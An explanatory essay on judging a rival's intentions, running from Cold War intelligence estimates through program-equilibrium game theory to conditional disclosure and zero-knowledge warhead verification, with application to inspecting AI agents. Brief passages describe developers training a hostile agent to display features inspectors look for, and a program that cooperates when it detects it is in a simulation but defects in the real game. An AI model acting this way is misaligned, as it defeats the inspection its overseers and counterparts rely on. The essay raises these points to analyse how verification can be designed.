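In 1976 the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, commissioned three outside groups to re-examine the data behind the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces and aims and see whether they would reach different conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* calls the agencies' analysts the "A Team" and the outsiders the "B Team". The historian Richard Pipes led the group on Soviet aims, which first met on August 18, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

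According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the group's task was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimate held. Pipes and his colleagues concluded that it could. They accused the agencies of relying too heavily on hard data from technical sensors and neglecting evidence about how Soviet leaders thought about war.

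A good case that the data fit hostile aims shows that a hostile Soviet Union would probably have produced such data. By Bayes' rule, the data make hostility more likely only if a less ambitious Soviet Union would have been less likely to produce them. A government that feared an attack could have built large numbers of accurate missiles, and so could one that planned to win a nuclear war. Team B had a mandate to look for the more threatening reading, so its finding one is weak evidence about Soviet aims.

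The exercise still exposed a real problem with the official estimates. Analysts could count weapons without knowing what the weapons were for. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a draft memo in the CIA's files, considers whether to discard the team's report or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

### Gorbachev's troop cuts and the evidence leaders used

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without requiring Western cuts in return. This is close to the cut in the Bayes example. It changed American minds less, and more slowly, than many theorists would expect from such a large sacrifice.

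President Reagan had already changed his mind. In Moscow that May, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era" when he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Yarhi-Milo traces this change partly to Soviet actions that involved real sacrifice, above all the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections and an independent judiciary. But Reagan also put great weight on four summit meetings, at which he came to like Gorbachev, and on favors Moscow could easily grant, such as letting some people leave the Soviet Union after he had privately given Gorbachev their names.

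The intelligence agencies revised their view of Soviet objectives much later, in mid-1989. In their joint estimates through 1987 and 1988, they had treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics to win time and weaken Western defense efforts. American assessments of the military balance changed only in late 1989, after the Soviet Union had begun to carry out the cuts. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, the agencies still warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

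Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until 1987, did not change his mind. In 1990 he wrote that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive plans. In terms of the Bayes example, he thought a hostile Soviet Union was about as likely to take these steps as a benign one. Someone who believes this about every friendly act cannot be reassured by any of them, however much the other side sacrifices.

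Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from the Carter administration, Reagan's second term and Britain before the Second World War. Leaders judged a rival's aims mainly by vivid personal impressions and by the actions that fitted their own theories. They did not treat the rival's military buildup as the main evidence in any of the three periods. Intelligence agencies did, partly because they had the most expertise in counting weapons. George Tenet, a later head of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

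Officials in the same government also read the same act differently. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter concluded that the Soviets were set on expansion. He felt betrayed because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at a summit six months earlier. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as mainly defensive and still considered Soviet aims opportunistic.

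Neither leaders' personal impressions nor intelligence agencies' estimates were reliable evidence of intentions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Reagan used much the same method with far better results. The agencies' analysts reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then using those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. They also overestimated the forces, which made the Soviet Union look more hostile.

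Because Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish who judged the rival correctly, and studies only observers from Western democracies, the findings cannot show whether leaders or analysts had the better method. They do count against simple claims that costly signals work or fail, since a signal's effect depended heavily on who received it. They also complicate Rosato's claim that the superpowers remained acutely uncertain until 1990, because by mid-1988 Reagan seems to have been fairly confident about Soviet intentions, though his intelligence agencies were not.

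### Whether an agent's code would be an index

An AI agent's code would be a stronger index than any available to Cold War governments, because it produces the agent's behavior. If the program is short enough for an inspector to read in full, this solves the problem of imitation. A hostile state can copy a peaceful state's troop cut and attack later, but a program that copies every line of a cooperative program, and contains nothing else, will behave the same way in every situation and so is cooperative too.

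Rosato's point about the future is also weaker for AI agents. A fixed program already determines how it will respond to situations that have not yet arisen, even if nobody has worked out the response. No comparable record existed of what Gorbachev's successors would do.

Even when the program inspectors see is the one that will run, an index is useful only to an observer who knows how it relates to the trait, as in Yarhi-Milo's example of unrest. Audits of large neural networks show that the relation between their weights and such traits is still poorly understood. Jervis's warning about manipulation also applies, because developers who know which features inspectors look for can train a hostile agent to display them. The more completely the agent imitates those features, the less the inspection changes the inspector's belief, as in the Bayes example.

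The agent's owner may also retrain or replace it after the inspection, and reading the agent's code will not reveal whether the owner intends to.

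## How reading the other's program can make cooperation stable

Game theorists use program games to work out what two agents could gain by reading each other's code if their owners could not replace them after an inspection. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's text as input and then chooses the player's move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player gains by switching programs alone. It can produce moves that are not an equilibrium of the original game.

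The idea dates to about 1984, and researchers reinvented it several times before Tennenholtz (2004) named it in *Program Equilibrium*. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld calls program games "quite a literal direct model" of how AI systems from different owners could deal with each other. For example, a charity that uses an AI system to divide its donations could publish the code that makes the decisions.

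### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit the copy-matching program, the files match and, with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2. If A switches to any other program, B's program defects because the files differ, so A gets 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2. The same is true for B, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

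In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, A is tempted to defect because B's move stays the same when A changes its own. Here A can change its move only by changing its program, and B's program responds to that change, so A cannot get the payoff of 3 for defecting alone. A conditional program can therefore overcome greed as well as fear.

Two simultaneous moves can depend on each other if each player responds to what the other has written, but conditions on the moves themselves can conflict. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The contradiction disappears if each shop responds to the text of the other's advertisement instead of the resulting price. The copy-matching program works this way, since it compares two files and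 never has to work out what the other program will do.

The comparison is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a comment is enough to break it. Programmers write comments for human readers, and the computer ignores them. But if B's copy contains one extra comment, the two files differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 0. An extra space would also make them defect, and so would writing the rule in reverse order ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate"). Players who talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but two companies that write their agents separately, perhaps years apart, almost certainly will not end up with the same one.

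Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the words and defected anyway. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

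A program can try to prove a theorem about its opponent. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed this approach using provability logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their programs had unlimited time to search for proofs, and Critch later extended the central result to programs with limited time.

Critch and colleagues call the basic proof-based program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all strings of up to k characters for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

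No opponent can exploit DUPOC if its proof system proves only true statements. DUPOC cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can get 3 against it. The most an opponent can get is 2, by cooperating in a way DUPOC can verify.

When DUPOC plays against a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This result is much harder to see. Each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will, and such a proof would apparently have to show that the other program finds a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent incorrectly guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

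The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" for any statement p, it can also prove p itself. For two copies of DUPOC, let p be the statement that they cooperate. Their code makes them cooperate if they find a proof of p, so the theorem's condition holds, and p follows.

This can look like a trick because the reasoning seems circular. The proof constructs a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, the two programs cooperate." The argument below leaves out the length limit at first.

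1. Suppose S is provable. The proof system can then also prove that S is provable. Combining these two facts gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
2. When such a proof exists, the programs find it and cooperate, because that is what their code tells them to do.
3. So if S is provable, the programs cooperate. But this is exactly what S states, which means that steps 1 and 2 have just proved S.
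4. Since S is provable, the programs cooperate.

The argument relies only on the fact that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation. It does not trace one program's search inside the other's, so the endless chain never starts.

Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch's bounded version adds a limit. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k, then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. For two copies of DUPOC, f(k) is k, which grows fast enough.

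Critch's result also avoids the fragility of copy-matching, because it covers any two programs that cooperate once they have a short enough proof that the other will. The programs can use different programming languages and different limits, and an extra comment does not prevent cooperation. Critch and colleagues describe a version that allows some randomness. It cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 80 percent when q is 0.9.

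Proof-based programs can be slow because the time needed to search every possible string grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds regardless of the search order, so a designer could have both programs check the expected proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. That works for short programs whose behavior someone already understands. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

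### Cooperating on the strength of a simulation

A program can also simulate its opponent to see what it does. If both programs do this, they will simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a small amount of randomness. Its program cooperates outright with probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's simulated move.

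When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program has probability e of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain, so the chain contains 1/e programs on average, or 20 if e is 0.05. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so the two programs always cooperate.

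Suppose one player submits a program that always defects. The simulation-based program cooperates with it only when it skips the simulation, which happens with probability e. The defector therefore gets 3 with probability e and 0 otherwise, an average of 3e. Cooperating would have given it 2, so defecting is worse as long as e is below 2/3. If e is 0.05, the defector averages 0.15.

A player might hope to do better by defecting only some of the time. In this version of the game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If an opponent cooperates with probability q, the simulation-based program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, so the opponent's average payoff is

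3[e + (1 − e)q] − q = 3e + (2 − 3e)q.

When e is below 2/3, the payoff rises steadily with q to a maximum of 2 at q = 1, so any amount of defection lowers the defector's own payoff. The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Because the players meet only once, his program copies a simulated move instead of a previous one. Unlike DUPOC, it can lose a little to a defector, on average e. But it can deal with an opponent that nobody understands, because it only has to run the opponent's code.

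The method is harder to apply with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts two simulations, each of which may start two more, and for small e the number grows without end. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, isn't always enough. If A sees B defect in a simulation, B may have been punishing C, and A cannot tell which of them to punish. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which the programs use to stop every simulation at the right depth. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach some of the outcomes that programs like Tennenholtz's can.

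In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) examines whether a proof-based program would cooperate with a simulation-based one, which matters if separate developers choose different methods. Löb's theorem suggests that they would cooperate. A proof that the simulation-based program cooperates would make the proof-based program cooperate. The simulation-based program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, would then cooperate too, so the proof would make its own conclusion true, as it does for two copies of DUPOC.

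### When the friendlier program does worse

CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses DUPOC's rule. It defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, so most people would expect two copies of it to cooperate at least as reliably as two copies of DUPOC.

Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large. A proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would cause it to defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. Each player gets 0, while two players who submitted the more suspicious DUPOC would get 2 each.

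With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no useful proof fits in 10 characters. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof that its opponent will defect, and defects too. CUPOD's cooperation can therefore depend on its failure to prove what its opponent will do. Critch and colleagues warn that two human institutions may likewise be cooperating only because neither can predict the other well enough to be sure of a betrayal. If the institutions become more transparent to each other, they may begin to expect defection and so cause it. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt DUPOC-like policies before they become more transparent. More generally, mutual inspection can destroy cooperation if the agents have the wrong rule for acting on what they learn.

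Experts' intuitions about these programs are unreliable, even those of the people who proved the theorems. One of the programs in the same paper defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues included an easy exercise to show that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues refuted that answer. Against such an opponent, the statement is true only if the program does not cooperate (in logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false). A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a program with a large enough limit on its proof search finds the proof and defects against the opponent that always cooperates.

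Critch and colleagues also left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but noted that the symmetry between the programs does not prove this. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, but it does not swap them inside the proof checker that both programs use. If the symmetry were perfect, the programs would make opposite moves, and DUPOC would have to be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it.

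In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap for a specific proof system. Its rules treat the two moves alike, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC's search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does, and the two always make opposite moves when they meet. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit, so DUPOC's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets −1. The proof assistant Lean checked the result, as part of about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents. Critch and colleagues did not fully specify their proof system, and a system that treated the two moves differently might need another argument.

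CUPOD cooperates in this match, but DUPOC cannot prove it within the limit. CUPOD cooperates because its search finds no proof, and proving that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails can take more than k characters. The same difficulty leaves other matches undecided. One program that Duclaux and colleagues study cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. Whether DUPOC cooperates with this program depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no short contradiction.

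### Which outcomes become possible

Most disputes allow many deals. Kalai and colleagues asked which deals two players could sustain in any game with a finite number of moves. They considered commitment devices in general, meaning anything that picks a player's move based on the other player's device. A program can be such a device, and so can a lawyer or a promise to match a competitor's price. Each player can also choose to play without a device.

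Their commitment folk theorem shows that devices can produce, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 0, because a player can always defect. The term "folk theorem" comes from similar results about repeated games, which many people knew before anyone published them.

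Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, is therefore an equilibrium. Another is a deal in which a coin toss decides whether both players cooperate or only B does, which gives A 2.5 on average and B 0.5. B accepts this because A's device will defect if B's device specifies any other deal, and B would then get 0. The most lopsided deal gives A about 2.67 on average and B 0.

Two players can base a deal on a coin toss without trusting each other or a referee to toss the coin. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. The fair deal is to choose the fighter at random, which gives each player 5 on average. Each player's device contains a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices use the fractional part of the two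 numbers' sum to choose the fighter. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other cannot influence the result. An earlier folk theorem by Tennenholtz covers only programs that randomize separately, which in this game can give the players equal payoffs of at most 3.125.

The theorem shows which outcomes players can sustain, but not which one they will get. If B submits a program that always defects, A cannot get more than 0, so two such programs are still an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that having so many equilibria requires a great deal of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Talking beforehand makes that fairly likely, but it may not be enough when each side wants the contract that favors it.

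To see how much of a problem the bad equilibria are in a small case, Duclaux and colleagues found every equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose among eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and several that simulate their opponents. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one group, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they choose at random among three programs, cooperate with each other 11 times out of 18, and get 1.5 each on average. In the third, they always defect. Every fully cooperative equilibrium uses DUPOC at least one ninth of the time, and no other program appears in all of them.

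They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5 percent did. This is encouraging, but the results depend on which programs the researchers chose. Real developers could choose from a far larger set, and some would look for programs that beat less careful variants of DUPOC.

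### Verifying a policy for one situation

DUPOC can prove that its opponent will cooperate without establishing what the opponent's owner wants. The owner may be hostile and may have submitted a cooperative program only because every alternative leads to a worse outcome for them. For this one game, the owner's motive makes no difference. DUPOC verifies a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in a given situation, and this can substitute for knowing an intention.

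Imitation is also no longer dangerous, even when the two programs have different texts, because a hostile player can get DUPOC to cooperate only by submitting a program that actually cooperates.

However, the guarantee covers only one move in one game with known payoffs, and a player may submit a different program for the next game. For a treaty that has to last for years, proving that a program would respond acceptably in every possible situation would be a much larger task than anything in these models.

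Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same kind of reasoning. Two organizations would first each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and let each other inspect their rules, culture and staff. Both would then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement has no legal force, but the two policies make it come true once both sides have read it. The logic is the same as for two copies of DUPOC, but the evidence is weaker. An inspector who has interviewed the staff has good reason to expect cooperation but no proof, and the staff can still change their minds.

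## How inspection could settle disputes over hidden strength

Program games such as Tennenholtz's assume that each player knows how much the other values every outcome. Real rivals rarely know this, a problem of private information that Fearon identified as a cause of war. If A could verify B's strength and willingness to fight, the two might avoid a war without either changing its aims.

### A war caused by one missing fact

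Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would win a war with probability 0.5. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.1, so war is worth 0.4 to A. It would reduce B's payoff by either 0.05 or 0.4, so war is worth either 0.45 or 0.1 to B. B knows which, but A considers the two equally likely. A demands a share of the prize, and B either accepts what is left or fights.

If A demands 0.55, B gets 0.45, which both kinds of B accept. If A demands 0.9, B gets 0.1, which only a high-cost B accepts. The larger demand gives A 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.65. This is more than 0.55, so A makes the larger demand and war follows half the time. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, lists this kind of gamble as the "risk-return trade-off".

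B cannot solve the problem by telling A what its costs are. A high-cost B would get 0.45 instead of 0.1 if it convinced A that its costs were low, so both kinds of B would claim low costs and A would learn nothing from the claim.

Now suppose A can verify B's cost before making a demand. A asks a low-cost B for 0.55 and a high-cost B for 0.9, both accept, and there is no war. A's average payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.725, while B still gets 0.45 or 0.1, exactly as before. The whole gain of 0.075 goes to A, because A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. (A war with a low-cost B would cost the two sides 0.15 in total, and it would have happened half the time.)

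Verification can hurt B. A prefers the larger demand only if the chance that B has high costs is above 0.3. If that chance is 0.2, A demands 0.55 and there is no war even without verification. Verification would only cut a high-cost B's share from 0.45 to 0.1. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes games of this type, in which the other side, if it knew everything, would leave the informed side with no more than it could get by walking away. In some equilibria, the informed side does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

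When both sides have secrets, it may be impossible to guarantee peace without verification. According to Clifton's agenda, as serialized by the Effective Altruism Foundation, Fey and Ramsay (2011) found that if both sides know the costs of war but not each other's strength, a settlement can guarantee peace only if those costs are large enough.

Suppose two armies are fighting over a prize worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Evenly matched armies each win half the time, and a strong army beats a weak one 90 percent of the time. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects to win 70 percent of the time. If war reduces each side's payoff by c, a strong side will settle for no less than 0.7 − c on average. A weak side can pretend to be strong, so a peaceful settlement has to give it just as much. The prize can cover both shares only if c is at least 0.2.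 If the two sides could verify each other's strength, they could divide the prize according to the true odds, and both would do better than in a war, however small c was.

### Why silence gives weakness away

B may disclose its costs even if nobody can compel it to. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that being able to prove what they know can lead everyone to reveal it, a process called unraveling. Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, gives the example of a salesman whose customers assume that any information he withholds is unfavorable to his product.

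Suppose B's strength entitles it to 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of a prize, all equally likely, and B can prove which. If B offers no proof, A offers it the average share that A thinks silent states deserve. If every kind of B stayed silent, A would offer 30 percent, so a B that deserved 40 or 50 would do better by proving it. Once those two disclose, the average among the rest falls to 20, so a B that deserves 30 discloses too. The average then falls to 15, and a B that deserves 20 discloses. Only a B that deserves 10 has no reason to disclose, so A can infer exactly how weak B is if it stays silent.

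In the war example this takes one step. A low-cost B proves that its costs are low, so A concludes that a silent B has high costs and demands 0.9 from it. The low-cost B only breaks even by proving its costs, but A can offer it slightly more than 0.45 and still gain, since a deal at 0.55 is worth 0.15 more to A than war.

Unraveling can stop if proof is burdensome, or if a B might stay silent for reasons other than having high costs. Suppose half of all low-cost Bs cannot prove their costs. Two thirds of silent Bs then have high costs, so A still demands 0.9 from all of them. War follows a quarter of the time, half as often as when no B can prove its costs.

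Unraveling can also fail when the evidence exposes a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country has a weak point at one of two sites, and inspectors who assess its army also learn which one. The war example can include this obstacle, using invented numbers. If A makes a surprise attack on B's weak site, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2. If A attacks the other site, A loses 0.15. When A has to guess, it would lose 0.025 on average by attacking, so it does not attack.

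If a low-cost B admits inspectors, A can still demand 0.55, and it can now attack the weak point as well. B would then end up with 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. It would get 0.45 by refusing the inspectors and fighting, so it refuses. A high-cost B refuses too, so A learns nothing from the refusal, demands 0.9 as before, and war again follows half the time. In this bargaining model, the transparency–security trade-off is that a low-cost B could keep the peace by proving its costs are low, but it cannot do so safely.

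### Disclosure that binds the inspector

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let B disclose only to an opponent that is bound not to exploit the information. They build on the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues. In their game, each player first receives some randomly drawn private information, called its type, and both players know how likely each type is. Each player then submits a device that can respond to the other's device. The device determines whether to disclose the player's type and what to do afterward. A player can withhold its type but cannot fake it.

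Suppose the two sides in the war example agree that A takes 0.5 from a low-cost B or 0.85 from a high-cost B, and leaves the weak point alone. B's device discloses B's type if A's device is the agreed one, and otherwise discloses nothing and fights. A's device keeps to the terms if B's device is the agreed one, and otherwise goes to war.

| | No inspection | Conditional disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
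| **A, on average** | 0.65 | 0.675 |
| **Low-cost B** | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| **High-cost B** | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| **Chance of war** | 50% | 0% |

Neither side gains by switching to a different device. If A submits one that would attack the weak point, B's device reveals nothing and fights, which leaves A with at most 0.4. If B submits one that conceals B's costs, B gets no more than it would expect from war. These terms also leave both kinds of B better off, unlike ordinary verification, because A's device commits A to a smaller demand.

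The main theorem covers all games of this kind. Devices can produce, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves with full knowledge of each other's types, as long as each type of each player gets at least a minimum. That minimum is what the type could still secure if the others held its payoff as low as they could without revealing their own secrets to it. The achievable outcomes include every efficient one that meets the minimum, where an outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that no equilibrium gives any player less than its minimum.

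An earlier theorem, published by Françoise Forges in 2013, covers devices that cannot verify types. It also requires that no player would gain by lying about its type. The terms above fail that requirement, because a high-cost B would claim to have low costs and get 0.5 instead of 0.15. Verified disclosure removes the requirement, which makes peace possible in cases like the two-army example with c below 0.2.

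The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Each device must be able to read the other and must control what its owner does. Disclosure must be truthful, and both players must start from the same probabilities. If the deal involves chance, they also need a source of random numbers that both trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no existing institution or AI system has these abilities, and they present the result as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate without a trusted third party. As with the earlier folk theorem, the players must still agree on one deal among many. A would prefer to take 0.54 from a low-cost B, and the theorem does not rule that out.

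### Programs that check before they disclose

The devices in the theorem recognize only one exact partner, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's copy-matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that evaluates the counterpart's behavior. Their program extends Oesterheld's, which simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move.

Before acting, the program simulates the other program to check whether it would disclose and, if so, whether it would keep to the deal. If the other program would do both, the program keeps to the deal. Otherwise it punishes. It checks the same two things when deciding whether to disclose. As in Oesterheld's program, a small chance of disclosing or cooperating without these checks ends the chain of simulations, and shared random numbers make the programs stop at the same depth. Each program's depth in the chain is hidden from it, because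 a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and break the deal in the real game.

Skipping checks leaves the program slightly exploitable. If it skips them with probability e and the largest possible payoff is u, a player who submits a different program can gain at most u[1/(1 − e)² − 1]. If e is 0.01 and u is 1, that gain is at most about 0.02. The program also discloses its secret to a hostile opponent with probability e, a loss that B cannot undo by punishing A afterward. With e at 0.01, a rival that could try 100 separate times would have about a 63 percent chance of learning the secret.

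A more basic difficulty is that an opponent who reads a program's full source code may find the private information in it before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating an agent's strategy code from its private information and showing only the strategy code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the broader objection that revealing source code may be impractical and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

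### Copies that inspect each other in a sealed box

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a less formal version. Each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. They work out what the two agents' devices would do and report only the resulting moves and any information the devices agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

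In the war example, A's copy would learn both B's costs and the site of B's weak point. A might be told only that the deal gives it 0.5. A could infer from these terms that B has low costs, but it would not learn the site. This protects B better than the theorem's devices do, because the box keeps the dangerous fact from A altogether. The devices let A learn everything and then stop A from using it, which works only as long as A's device controls A.

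Conditional disclosure would remove Coe and Vaynman's limit on how much inspectors may learn, as long as the inspecting side cannot escape its commitment. The box would also remove it, as long as nothing leaks. Together they would ease the trade-off more than any past arms control inspection has, but they are still only proposals. Both also depend on each agent placing a true copy in the box, which is a separate problem.

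The agents don't need a mediator to judge the deal, but someone has to build the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that secure multi-party computation might help. These cryptographic methods let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Copies of independently trained neural networks may also be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers have coordinated.

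### Zero-knowledge proofs

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. If a treaty required a state to dismantle warheads, the state could take apart a mock-up and hide the real weapon. Inspectors would have to confirm that the object was a real warhead without learning its design. A rival could use the design to model the weapon, and other states or terrorists could use it to build their own. Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, bombers and launchers.

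One traditional approach is an information barrier, a machine that takes sensitive measurements but shows inspectors only a green or red light. The host must be sure the machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure the host has not rigged the light. Modern chips contain millions of parts too small for X-rays to check, so neither side can be certain. A sealed box for AI agents would have much the same weakness.

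A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. By contrast, the usual proof that a large number is not prime reveals its factors. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, presented in 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain that anyone can convert such a proof into a zero-knowledge one. (Alex Glaser is a different researcher from Charles Glaser, who debated Rosato.) The converted proof is a series of random challenges that a bluffer will probably fail.

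They illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both buckets. If the bags hold 75 marbles each and the buckets started with 400, Bob finds 475 in both. He learns that the bags match, but almost nothing about how many marbles they held. If Alice rigs one pair to hide a difference between the bags, Bob leaves that pair unchecked only one time in ten.

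If B could prove in this way that its war costs were low, it would not need to reveal its weak point or bind A. A would still lose on average by guessing the site, so B could safely offer the proof, and unraveling would work again. However, the proof only covers numbers in a computer, and someone still has to check that they describe the real army. What B needs to prove may also be the weakness itself, such as how many of its missiles would survive a first strike. In that case B cannot prove its strength without exposing the weakness, and only a commitment by A will help.

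### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston developed the marble game into a method for inspecting warheads. Inspectors compare each declared warhead with a reference warhead they already trust, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. A neutron beam passes through each object onto an array of detectors, which would normally record an image of its interior.

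The host hides the image by secretly loading the detectors beforehand with the image's negative. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 5,000 counts per detector, and the reference warhead would let 1,800 neutrons reach a certain detector. The host loads that detector with 3,200 counts. If the inspected warhead is identical, that detector and all the others end at 5,000, apart from random variation. Detectors that had not been preloaded would show the same total if the beam met no object. The inspectors therefore learn only that the warheads match.

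A dishonest host could load one array with the negative of a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which array to use on which object (Physics World, *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*). With one reference warhead and one fake, the host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in each round and about a 3 percent chance of escaping it in all five of five rounds.

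In the 2012 simulations, a similar design detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified weapon core, and the replacement of the plutonium with lead. A first physical test at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in 2016 used two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel. Matching arrangements gave a flat result, and the detectors clearly identified three of the four altered ones. In the fourth, the researchers had replaced a single steel cube with aluminum. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1 percent of the time, so inspectors would have needed to repeat the test.

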